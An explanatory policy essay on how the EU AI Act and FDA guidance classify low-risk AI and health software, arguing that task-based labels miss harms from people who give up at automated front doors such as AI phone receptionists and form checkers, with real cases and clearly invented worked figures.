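# Low-risk labels for AI tasks and the harms they can miss

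## How can an AI system do harm without making a wrong decision?

Many regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) sort systems by risk, putting strict duties on those that could do serious harm and leaving the rest largely alone. The European Union does this in its AI Act, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does something similar for health software. Both start largely from a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider states in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organization that uses it, such as a hospital or benefits office. A system meant for a minor task, such as taking messages or booking appointments, usually gets a low-risk label, meaning any classification that spares it the strictest duties. But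 some people may give up at one of these minor steps and never reach the service they need. Automation can also bring in people whom the older service kept out.

A hypothetical booking assistant answers the phone at a doctor's surgery and gives every caller who finishes the conversation the right appointment with the right doctor. But some callers hang up because they dislike talking to a machine or cannot follow its questions, and a few of them have symptoms that a doctor should see. An auditor who checked every booking would find nothing wrong, because the callers who were harmed have no bookings.

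Real assistants of this kind already answer phones in England, where most patients reach the National Health Service (NHS) through a general practitioner (GP). Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) looks at an AI receptionist, often called Emma, used across South Yorkshire. Emma answers at once, asks why the caller is ringing, asks further questions and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads it, and a GP makes any clinical decision. In Rotherham, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* (2026), a woman recovering from a stroke tried several times to book through Emma, which could not make out her speech. She registered with another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system. Unlike the invented assistant, Emma makes mistakes, since it mishears people. But a regulator looking for wrong diagnoses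 would see these as small errors, and the patient lost her surgery because she stopped trying to book.

Neither source gives a rate. Healthwatch Doncaster warns that people mostly contact it when something has gone wrong, while Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, told The Next Web that more than 90% of patients report an improvement.

### Why regulators rank risk

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Anyone willing to put a number on a death and on a lost afternoon could then compare a faulty dosing tool that would kill one patient in a million with a confusing form that would waste an afternoon for one applicant in ten. The wording is close to that of the EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety, which the European Union Agency for Railways quotes in its entry *Risk*. In that regulation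 the harm comes from a "hazard", which fits a toaster better than a phone line. A caller who hangs up has met only a nuisance, and the harm comes later, from the illness or debt that nobody dealt with.

During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed a fuller definition of "significant risk", which the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reproduces. It added intensity, duration, and the ability to affect one person, many people or a particular group. The adopted article has no such definition. Those additions would have described the booking assistant's harm fairly well, because it is tiny for the average caller and heavy for a few, who often have something in common, such as impaired speech.

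Sorting systems by risk still makes sense because testing, logging and human oversight take money and expert time, and a regulator gets more safety by requiring them where the probability and severity of harm are high. In October 2026 the British telecoms company BT began selling an AI receptionist to tradespeople, retailers and estate agents, as Mobile News reported in *BT launches AI receptionist for businesses on any UK network*. Few people would want a plumber to do the same paperwork as a hospital that automates emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The EU classes emergency triage as high-risk and imposes duties that do not apply to a booking line. A 2026 amendment, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, has since narrowed the term "safety component" to systems that could harm people's health and safety or their property.

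*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) objects to the ranking itself because it ignores who has the power to rank and because some harms ranked "minimal" are serious. The harms it lists include allocative harms, where resources are shared unfairly, and quality-of-service harms, where a system serves some groups worse than others. Emma's trouble with the Yorkshire accent is a clear quality-of-service harm. Its severity depends on what happens to the caller afterwards, which nobody can learn by examining the booking task alone.

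### The task and the pathway

A pathway is the sequence of steps from a person's need to the service that meets it. The first step is the front door, meaning the phone line, form, chatbot or booking tool that a person must get through. *It shouldn't be this hard* (2026), from the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Patients Association, likewise describes general practice as the front door to the NHS, with a maze behind it for too many patients. An assessor judges a task by what the system does with the cases it receives, but to judge a pathway, the assessor has to follow everybody who had the need until they get the service or stop trying.

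An AI system can do harm without making a wrong decision, as happened at one of the surgeries that Healthwatch Doncaster visited. The harm would not have shown in the transcript of any single call to Emma, the surgery's AI phone system. Patients who could not use Emma went to the building before it opened at eight and took the same-day appointments. Callers who had answered Emma's questions then found none left, complained of queue jumping and took their anger out on receptionists. The surgery responded by ending same-day booking in person, the one route that had worked for people who could not manage the phone. It has since turned Emma off.

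Staff time can also shift from one task to another. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a Washington research group, argues that when the US Social Security Administration (SSA) reassigned staff to its national phone line, it answered calls faster but its other work for the public suffered.

People also leave a pathway gradually. Disengagement is taking part less fully while still in contact, for example by giving shorter answers or skipping sessions. Older patients in South Yorkshire told Healthwatch Doncaster that they were frightened of saying the wrong thing and being cut off, and a frightened caller may well say less than the doctor needs to know. Dropout is leaving the pathway before the need is met or the course is finished. One Rotherham patient described hanging up and "not bothering to try and book an appointment". A caller who hangs up on the machine but walks to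 the surgery and sees a doctor has not dropped out. Loss of trust is harder to observe because it is a belief. The person no longer expects the service to help and may not turn to it next time. Some patients in South Yorkshire changed surgery because they no longer believed they could reach their doctor.

### Counting the people who go without

Every front door loses some people, so the dropout rate of an automated step means little by itself. The useful quantity is excess dropout, which is dropout under the automated step minus dropout under the service it replaced. It can be negative. The number of people harmed is then roughly:

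people harmed = contacts × excess dropout × share who needed the service × share who find no other route

The last two shares describe the people who account for the difference between the old service and the new one. They may not match the shares among callers in general.

The figures below are invented. A group of surgeries takes 100,000 calls, and 9% of callers drop out at the new booking assistant. One in ten of the people affected needed care, and half of those find no other way to get it. In the left-hand column, receptionists used to lose 6% of callers, and in the right-hand column, a phone queue used to lose 15%.

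| | Old service lost 6% | Old service lost 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Excess dropout | +3 points | −6 points |
| Change in callers who drop out | 3,000 more | 6,000 fewer |
| Of these, needed care | 300 | 600 |
| Of these, no other route | 150 | 300 |
| Result | 150 people go without | 300 people gain care |

The assistant is the same in both columns and makes no wrong bookings in either. The columns differ in what the replaced service would have done with the same callers. In the left-hand case, each call has a 0.15% chance of ending in harm, or about one in 670. An assessor who looked at calls one at a time could reasonably call that risk negligible, but the assistant takes so many calls that 150 people are harmed.

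The formula is crude in other ways. It counts people without accounting for severity, so a missed repeat prescription weighs the same as a missed cancer. It also leaves out people who get care late. It requires the number of people, but phone systems count calls, so a person who rings three times and gets through on the third can look like two dropouts.

The right-hand column has support from real cases. The first Doncaster surgery to adopt an AI receptionist did so because patients' top complaint in every survey was that they could not get through on the phone. Healthwatch Doncaster reports that the system there is going well. Another surgery had been losing receptionists faster than it could replace them, so the fair comparison there is with an understaffed phone line, not one that includes the receptionists it could not hire. In a survey that Mobile News cites, 67% of small firms estimated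 that they lose business on a typical day because of one or more unanswered calls, though BT commissioned the survey and sells a remedy.

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) describes a similar case at a Florida practice that took 400 to 500 calls a day and often had more than 500 messages waiting. After an AI phone line took over in March 2026, the backlog fell below ten. The practice did its own evaluation, which credits the system with capturing new patients who used to abandon their calls. The evaluation gives no dropout rate for either period and lists the number of encounters before the change as "unknown", so readers can only guess at the size of the gain.

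NHS England's *Cloud Based Telephony Data in General Practice, August 2026* (2026) covers 27.2 million calls to 5,327 practices in one month. In 10.4% of them, callers gave up while queuing for a member of staff or reached voicemail. If the older service had that dropout rate, the invented assistant, at 9%, would do slightly better, by 70 people in every 100,000 calls. This is only a rough comparison, since some of those callers will have rung back and got through. But at this volume, one percentage point of dropout is about 270,000 calls a month, so even small differences in dropout are worth measuring.

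### Why the harm leaves few traces

Safety systems mostly rely on events that prompt an investigation, such as a nurse reporting a wrong dose or a claimant appealing a wrong refusal. A caller who gives up produces no such event. One patient in South Yorkshire, in serious pain, rang a surgery whose phone system kept repeating itself and could not understand her. She was told to go to the hospital emergency department, and hung up in tears. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that the figures the surgery receives count that call as answered.

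The national statistics have the same gap on a larger scale. NHS England classes 89.6% of the August calls as "dealt with", including the 25.3% (nearly 6.9 million calls) that ended during the automated stage, before the caller joined any queue. Many of these calls succeeded, because the caller pressed a button to reach another service or checked an existing appointment. In others, the caller hung up. NHS England's guidance, *Cloud Based Telephony in General Practice*, explains that the data cannot show why a person rang, who they were or what happened next, so nobody can calculate a dropout rate from the 25.3%.

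People who leave are also missing from the measures that might have revealed their leaving. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the US agency's Office of the Inspector General, found that the published figures for the national phone line were accurate. But about 25 million calls in fiscal year 2025 ended without service, and the agency's waiting-time averages exclude them. The headline measure, average speed of answer, was 7 minutes in September 2025. It counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes, although callbacks that month took about an hour on average. The survey after each call, in which 87% of respondents reported that the agency had resolved their issue at first contact, goes only to callers who spoke to an employee. Callers served only by automation could leave feedback on a website.

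This audit is not a case against automation. The agency served 68 million callers that year, 65% more than the year before, and calls handled by automation rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. Most of the ways the 25 million calls failed are problems of a staffed queue: people hung up while waiting for an employee, missed a callback, never received one, or found every line busy. The older service also kept poor records of the callers it lost. Measuring excess dropout means subtracting the old service's dropout from the new one's, and often neither figure exists.

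Delay makes the connection even harder to see. Suppose a man hangs up on a booking line in March with a cough he half expects to clear, and a hospital finds the tumour causing it in September. The hospital will record a late diagnosis, but it has no reason to ask about a phone call, and he may have forgotten it.

Responsibility is also scattered. The assistant's supplier holds the call logs, the surgery holds the written requests, the emergency department sees whoever turns up, and the practice across town registers a new patient. Each may be doing its own step properly. At the Florida practice, Espinosa and colleagues did not link the AI line's records to the scheduling system to find out which inquiries ended in a visit. They also report 400 to 500 calls a day but only about 64 recorded encounters a day. Repeat calls in a single thread or callers who hung up early might explain the gap,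 but we can't tell from the two counts alone. Healthwatch Doncaster now asks surgeries to count the people who gave up, and notes that almost nobody does this.

### Administrative burden

Public administration scholars were studying why people give up on services long before AI receptionists existed. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, describe three costs that people bear when they deal with the state. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to get it. Compliance costs are the time and trouble of meeting requirements such as forms, documents and fees. Psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy involved. Martin, Delaney and Doyle, in a working paper from University College Dublin, note that people also face such costs outside government, for example when switching insurer or returning goods.

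All of these costs occur on the South Yorkshire phone lines. Surgeries can keep a list of phone numbers that always go straight to a person, but almost no patients know it exists, which is a learning cost. Some surgeries accept requests to join the list only by email or online form, so patients have to use one digital system to avoid another. When Emma cannot make out the name of a medicine, it may ask the caller to spell it in the phonetic alphabet. This is reasonable because a misheard name could lead to the wrong drug, but the compliance cost falls on people with strong accents or uncommon names. Callers' fear of saying the wrong thing is a psychological cost.

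Herd and Moynihan hold that burdens are also "constructed", meaning that somebody chose them or failed to remove them. Emma is an example, since the surgery controls how many times a caller must ask before reaching a human.

Herd and Moynihan cite an experiment in which helping families complete the US application for student aid raised college enrolment by 29%, which is strong evidence that a form can keep people from something they want. They also compare take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. It is near 100% for Social Security pensions and about 65% for food stamps, which demand far more proof. Herd and Moynihan's later article, *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (2025), puts take-up at 82% for food stamps and 28% for cash welfare for families, according to the blog Healthcare Economist (2025). Take-up is weaker evidence than the experiment because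 the people who don't receive a benefit include those who never heard of the programme or did not want it, as well as those who gave up.

Automation can raise or lower each cost. It raised them when Indiana automated its welfare applications and enrolment fell. But *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), a paper on AI agents that deal with agencies on a citizen's behalf, argues that such agents could lower all three costs by reading long rules, preparing submissions and sparing people repeated contact with officials. Emma can converse in several languages, so some patients might not need a relative to describe their symptoms, although nobody at one surgery knew whether anyone had used the function. Many patients, especially younger ones, told Healthwatch Doncaster that they prefer Emma, some because they would rather not explain themselves to a person.

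Burdens also accumulate over time, which Moynihan has argued should not be obscured by looking at a single encounter. Someone who has already fought an insurer and a benefits office that week may hang up on a booking call that a rested person would finish.

This literature also suggests that the third term of the formula, the share of leavers who needed the service, may be high. Bad health makes paperwork harder, so the sickest may leave first. Deshpande and Li found that when Social Security offices closed, access to disability benefits fell most among people with more severe disabilities and less education. Moynihan, in *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, sets such evidence against an older view in economics that the share will be low. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed in 1982 that an "ordeal", a hassle with no purpose of its own, can direct scarce help to the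 right people, because those who need it least will give up first.

One of Moynihan's own examples supports the ordeal theory, though he is on the other side of this dispute. The hassle of signing up for health insurance mostly deters younger and healthier people, as the theory predicts. He counts this as a failure because an insurance pool needs healthy members. The share of people in need among those who leave probably varies by service and has to be measured for each one.

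The share of callers who need care can also differ between the people an assistant brings in and the people it drives away. In the version of the invented surgeries where the old queue lost 15,000 callers and the assistant loses 9,000, the net improvement is 6,000. That might be 12,000 callers who used to give up in the queue and now get through, minus 6,000 who would have waited for a receptionist but now hang up on the assistant. If one in ten callers in both groups needs care, and half of those have no other route to it, 600 people gain care and 300 lose it, which gives the 300 in the table. Now suppose the callers who hang up on the assistant are older and sicker, and one in five of them needs care. Then 600 gain care and 600 lose it, so no more people get care than before, even though the dropout rate has still fallen from 15% to 9%.

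## How does the EU AI Act decide that a system is not high-risk?

Under the EU AI Act, a provider classifies a system by comparing its intended purpose with two lists in the Act's annexes. If the purpose matches nothing on either list, the system is not high-risk. If it matches an entry on the second list, Annex III, the provider can still claim an exemption for minor tasks under Article 6(3). A booking line may therefore get a low-risk label because it matches neither list, and a form checker may get one because its task is minor. In both cases, the provider does not have to estimate how many people will give up on the system.

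The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but face the strictest requirements, which are meant to ensure that they work accurately and that someone has assessed their risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Limited-risk systems, such as ordinary chatbots, mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and the Act sets no rules for minimal-risk systems. Emma answers phones in England, where the Act does not apply, but anyone selling the same product to a clinic in Dublin would have to work out its risk level.

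### Two routes to high-risk status

The first list, Annex I, consists of EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a check by an independent body before sale. Software that diagnoses disease can become high-risk this way. A phone line that only takes bookings almost certainly can't. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made this even less likely by narrowing the term "safety component" to exclude systems that the provider means solely for user assistance, service efficiency, automation or convenience. Most AI receptionists would fit that description.

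Annex III covers stand-alone systems in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches one of the specific uses listed for that area, and the list is closed. The main guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May with worked examples for every area. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

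Point 5 of Annex III, on essential services, matters most for systems that people go through to reach a service. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients. The other two entries are about credit scores and about life and health insurance.

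Whether a system matches an entry on the list depends on its intended purpose, which the European Commission calls "the only relevant determinant". Adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from matching an entry, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. The provider also has to classify the system before putting it on the market, and so before seeing how people respond to it in use.

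Since the provider writes the description, it might be tempted to describe the system's purpose too narrowly, which the European Commission tries to prevent. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the purpose. Excluding emergency triage in the terms of service is not enough if the sales brochure promotes the product for triage. A hospital that buys a booking assistant and sets it to sort emergency patients by urgency can also take on the provider's duties. These rules deal with people who use a system for more than its provider admits. They do not cover callers who give up, because those callers are neither using the system as intended nor misusing it.

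### The exemption for minor tasks

A system that does match an entry in Annex III escapes the high-risk label if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data, filing documents into fixed folders or spotting duplicates. A system that scores documents or marks them as more or less useful does not qualify, because it makes a value judgement.
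- (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by tidying the language of a promotion report that a manager has finished. The improvement should not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position.
- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as when a public office checks whether its staff have been treating similar claims alike. It must not replace or influence a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
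- (d) It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant law for a caseworker. A system that recommends an outcome in the case at hand is doing more than preparing.

The European Commission explains that a system that meets any one of these four conditions typically does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and so does not create a significant risk of harm. Influence here means an effect on the substance of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

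The Commission also holds that a system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate assessment of harm. Its provider may treat it as posing no significant risk, even though some risks might remain. Article 6(3) leaves a little room for argument on this. It exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and the word "including" suggests that influence on decisions is not the only thing that matters. But the next sentence applies the exemption wherever any of the four conditions holds, which supports the Commission's reading. The Commission adds that providers must interpret the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

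No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting applicants by age is not necessarily profiling, but a form checker that also predicted which applicants were likely to be dishonest would be profiling them, so it would be high-risk even if its other tasks were minor.

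The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must record the system's intended purpose, the Annex III entry it matches, the exemption condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. It must keep this assessment ready for the national authorities and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can overrule the provider's decision, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. Unless they overrule it, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet the high-risk duties. These include an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which certain deployers of Annex III systems will have to carry out before using them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

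A provider must document and register a system it considers not high-risk only if the system matches an entry in Annex III and is exempt under Article 6(3). An exempt form checker in a benefits office will therefore appear in the EU database with a reason for its exemption, while a booking assistant that matches no entry may not appear there, even if it serves far more people.

### Similar tasks with different labels

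Each row of the table below pairs two tasks that look alike and that the European Commission classifies differently in the draft guidelines.

| Not high-risk | High-risk | Why the second task is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling medical appointments | Prioritising patients in an emergency department | Annex III lists emergency triage |
| Returning incomplete forms to applicants | Flagging benefit claims for possible errors or fraud | Flagged claims can face scrutiny, delay or refusal |
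| Naming the office that should assess a benefits application | Assessing whether a healthcare application needs an in-depth examination by an outside body | The assessment is a decisive step towards getting care |
| Transcribing unclear emergency calls and picking out keywords | Listening to emergency calls for signs of a threat to life | The system helps to classify the call |
| Identifying people who need preventive care | Inviting people to screening after checking their eligibility | The system evaluates eligibility |

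Only the form checker needs the Article 6(3) exemption. The other tasks in the left-hand column fall outside points 5(a) and 5(d) altogether.

The Commission leaves out appointment scheduling because it is not one of the uses listed in point 5(d) and "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies". Both reasons apply to most calls to a doctor's surgery, and also to the call in the earlier example, where a man hung up on a booking line and his tumour then went undiagnosed for months.

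The Commission discusses scheduling only under point 5(d). Its reasoning on point 5(a) suggests that an assistant that gives each caller the next free slot would fall outside that entry too, because it does not judge whether anyone is eligible for care. An assistant that decides who is ill enough for a scarce same-day appointment is harder to classify. The Commission treats a tool that divides limited hours of home care among eligible people as high-risk because it materially influences access to an essential service, and same-day appointments are similarly scarce. But point 5(a) applies only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, so the same software could be classified differently in a public clinic and a private one.

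The Commission also puts systems that deal with call traffic and lost connections on the emergency network outside point 5(d), the entry on emergency calls. It accepts that such a system "may affect the availability of services", which could mean that people fail to get through, but reasons that the system is not inherently responsible for triggering harmful outcomes. The system might still count as critical infrastructure under a different entry.

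The form checker is the least settled of the examples. The Commission gives it one sentence, which says only that returning incomplete forms "could be classified as a narrow procedural task". It is sensible to treat it more lightly than the fraud tool, because anyone can check whether a signature is missing, whereas a sign of fraud is a judgement about the claimant. But the Commission says the fraud tool is high-risk because a flagged claim can be delayed, suspended or refused. Returning a form also causes delay, and an applicant who never sends it back ends up with the same result as a refusal.

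Deciding whether a form is complete can also take judgement. If a form requires proof of illness, for example, somebody has to decide whether a pharmacist's note counts. A checker that sent forms back because the evidence looked weak would be evaluating them, and under the Commission's account of value judgements it should lose the exemption. Many applicants would not be able to tell whether their form had been returned by a checker like this or by one that only checked for completeness.

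The Commission gives the example of a mental health crisis chatbot that assesses how severe and urgent people's messages to an emergency mental health service are, without making a clinical assessment. It is high-risk because it directs the service's response, might misclassify someone and acts as the first stage of emergency triage. These reasons do not include the possibility that a person finds the questions cold and stops typing. But because the chatbot is high-risk, its provider has to assess risks to users' health more generally, which could reasonably include the risk of people leaving in the middle of a crisis. The example does not extend to a wellbeing app with no link to an emergency service, although someone in crisis might well turn to one.

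The people who say less may be even harder to detect than the people who leave. One of the Commission's exempt systems transcribes a conversation between an official and a benefits applicant, then writes a summary that the official uses in deciding the claim. The exemption holds as long as the official is present and can check the summary. This protects the applicant against an inaccurate summary. It would not help an applicant who mentioned fewer of her difficulties because a machine was taking notes, since the summary would be accurate and the official would find nothing to correct.

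### People who leave before any decision

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a year, and an AI form checker correctly returns the 2,000 that are incomplete. Of those 2,000 applicants, 300 never reply, including 200 who were entitled to benefits. Officials decide the other 9,700 cases as they would have without the checker. The provider can truthfully state that the checker does not influence the outcome of any decision, because nobody made a decision in the 300 lost cases. If an AI eligibility tool had wrongly refused the same 200 people, it would be high-risk, and its provider would have to show that it worked accurately.

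This is a correct description of the exemption. The test is whether the system affects decisions, and no decision is made about a person who gives up beforehand. Excess dropout doesn't affect the result either. If 400 applicants used to drop out when officials returned the forms, then 100 fewer people drop out with the checker, but the provider's classification would be the same.

A lawyer for the 200 might argue that returning a form is a kind of refusal. Point 5(a) mentions granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming benefits, and the European Commission reads it as also covering denial, based on a recital in the Act and what it calls a "holistic approach". Together with the narrow reading of the exemptions, this would give the argument some support. But the Commission's own example of the form checker supports the opposite conclusion, and a court would probably take that into account.

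The Commission does recognise that people can lose a benefit without a formal refusal. It classes as high-risk a system that assesses eligibility for unemployment or income support and ranks the applications when an office has more than it can process, because ranking affects "the granting, timing or effective access" to the benefit. "Effective access" could describe the problem of the 300 applicants, who were free to reapply but did not. But the wording applies to systems that have evaluated applications already in the queue, and a checker that keeps an application out of the queue has not evaluated it.

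When several AI systems together influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as one, so that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk label by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. This includes AI agents that carry out a chain of linked actions. If the form checker passed the applicants' details to an AI tool that recommended whether to pay them, the pair could count as a single high-risk system, and the checker would lose its exemption even though its own task had not changed. It would keep the exemption only if it were genuinely separable and its output did not feed into anything that materially influenced the case.

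As offices automate more steps, this rule should bring more intake systems under the high-risk duties. But where a person reads every form and decides, the same form checker stays exempt, even though the same applicants may give up on it. The rule also doesn't cover stand-alone booking lines, which are the simplest kind of intake system and probably the most common.

### What may still change

The Commission can add uses to Annex III and modify the conditions in Article 6(3) through a delegated act, without a new Act. Under Article 7, a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other factors, how intense the harm is and whether it affects many people or falls disproportionately on one group. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted similar wording in the definition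 of "significant risk". Point 5 covers "access to and enjoyment of" essential services, so an entry for systems that handle people's contact with a benefits office would fit there.

Such an entry would need evidence, though. Article 7 also directs the Commission to consider harm that has already happened, as shown by reports or documented allegations, but people who hang up or abandon a form seldom file a report or make a documented allegation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the Commission completed its first yearly review of Annex III on 22 May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it. This is unsurprising because the rules for high-risk systems had not started to apply.

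The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the EU's Official Journal nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and did not publish the first standards until October 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but the European Commission gives providers and deployers of high-risk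 systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A benefits office could therefore use an AI eligibility tool for several more years before the duties apply to it.

The amendment the Commission proposed in November 2025 would have dropped the registration duty for providers that rely on Article 6(3), which could have made exempt systems harder to trace. The deal Parliament and Council reached on 7 May 2026 reinstated mandatory registration, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The Commission's draft guidelines, published twelve days later and already using the new dates, include registration among the duties of a provider that claims the exemption.

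The Commission was supposed to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Arendt's *AI Act* timeline. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July, and the amendment now gives it until August 2027 to finish. It does not appear to have adopted a final version. Uuk's late November 2026 list of developments includes a new draft template for fundamental rights assessments but no final guidelines on classification. All the examples in the table are therefore provisional. The exclusion of appointment scheduling is likely to survive because it follows from the wording of Annex III. The form checker's exemption depends on one sentence and the word "could", and the Commission could withdraw or limit it without changing the law.

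## How does the FDA decide that health software needs no review?

Health software can reach American patients without FDA review if it falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, or if it is a device to which the FDA has chosen not to apply its rules. Either way, the result depends mostly on what the maker claims the software is for, much as in the EU. For wellness products the FDA also considers safety, but its examples involve burns, infections and electrical stimulation, and none involves a person who puts off seeing a doctor. When the FDA does review therapy software, it counts ineffective treatment and delayed access among the risks.

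### When software is a device

Under US law, an instrument or machine is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software can meet this definition too. A breathing exercise app could be a device if its maker claims that it treats panic disorder, but not if the maker claims only that it helps people relax.

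The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five groups of software functions from the definition of a medical device. One group is administrative support for healthcare facilities, and the Act's examples include appointment schedules, billing, admissions and eligibility for health benefits. The other groups are software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, tools that store or display test results and similar data, and some decision support for clinicians.

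The FDA therefore does not regulate a booking assistant that only makes bookings, even if many callers hang up on it. This is reasonable, since the FDA's expertise is in whether medical products work, and an appointment diary is not one. But Congress also excluded eligibility software, which the EU treats as high-risk when a public authority uses it to decide who gets healthcare.

The assistant would probably count as a device if it gave callers medical advice, such as telling one that his cough could wait until next week. The FDA's position in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is that software is a device if it makes recommendations to patients or caregivers rather than to health professionals.

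### Enforcement discretion

Some software is a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the legal requirements that still apply to it. The agency calls this enforcement discretion. *General Wellness* (2026), one of two guidances the FDA issued on 6 January 2026, applies this approach to low-risk wellness products. The agency does not intend to examine these products to find out whether they are devices, or to check whether their makers register them, notify it before sale, label them properly, follow quality rules in manufacturing or report injuries and malfunctions.

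A maker can therefore classify its own product without telling anyone, whereas an EU provider that claims the exemption for minor tasks must register its system. Without injury reports, the FDA also knows less about what goes wrong. The FDA warns that falling under this policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. Its guidance does not bind the agency, so it could take a stricter position without a new law.

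### The test for wellness products

A product qualifies if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to the safety of users and other people.

Under the first condition, a maker can claim to improve general health without mentioning any disease, for example by helping people to manage stress, sleep better or lose weight. It can also mention a chronic disease if experts generally accept that healthy living helps with it, but the claim must be worded in a particular way, such as "may help living well with" the disease. In the FDA's examples, an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise can claim that these habits may help people to live well with anxiety, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder takes the product outside the policy. The FDA considers advertising, the user interface and what the product does as well as the official statement of purpose, so a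 disclaimer would not keep an app that gives treatment guidance within the policy.

The two kinds of claim have different legal consequences for software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*. Low-risk software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device, because Congress excluded it. The FDA uses enforcement discretion for low-risk software that links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, which means it chooses not to enforce device rules but could decide to regulate that software.

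For the second condition, the maker answers three questions, and a single yes means that the product is not low-risk:

1. Is it invasive, meaning that it pierces the skin or mucous membranes?
2. Is it implanted?
3. Does it involve an intervention or technology that may put people's safety at risk without specific regulatory controls, as lasers and radiation do?

The FDA also recommends that makers consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type. Its examples of products that are not low-risk are tanning lamps, cosmetic implants, skin lasers, a nerve stimulator that claims to improve memory, and an athletic test that draws blood, all of which act physically on the body. Its low-risk examples include an app that plays relaxing music and a food diary that alerts its user to unhealthy eating. The FDA acknowledges that inaccurate readings from an exercise tracker are a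 risk, but does not think the risk calls for controls when the maker claims nothing about disease.

Suppose a woman with undiagnosed depression uses a stress app for six months, finds it useless and concludes that nothing will help her. The app is neither invasive nor implanted. The third question is broad enough to cover her case, since untreated depression endangers her, but the FDA gives no example of that kind. A critic could argue more strongly from the FDA's recommendation to look at similar products. The FDA regulates software that treats psychiatric disorders with behavioural therapy, so an app that offers the same exercises for stress might not count as low-risk. The FDA does not draw that conclusion in the guidance, and its example of such a comparison is a device that can injure tissue.

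When a reading falls outside the normal wellness range, the FDA lets a wellness product such as a wristband notify its wearer that a health professional's evaluation could be helpful. The notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. These limits stop makers from selling an unreviewed diagnostic tool as a fitness band. They also mean that a person with dangerously high blood pressure gets only a mild suggestion, which is easy to ignore. The wristband may still bring some people to a doctor sooner, since they might otherwise have had no warning.

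### The test for decision support

The other January guidance concerns software that advises clinicians, for example by suggesting treatments on the basis of a patient's record. Congress excluded such software from the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria, as the FDA interprets them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
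2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

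Software that suggests a list of asthma drugs to a doctor can meet all four criteria. Software that reads a heart trace to detect an irregular rhythm fails the first, so it remains a device even if a cardiologist checks every result.

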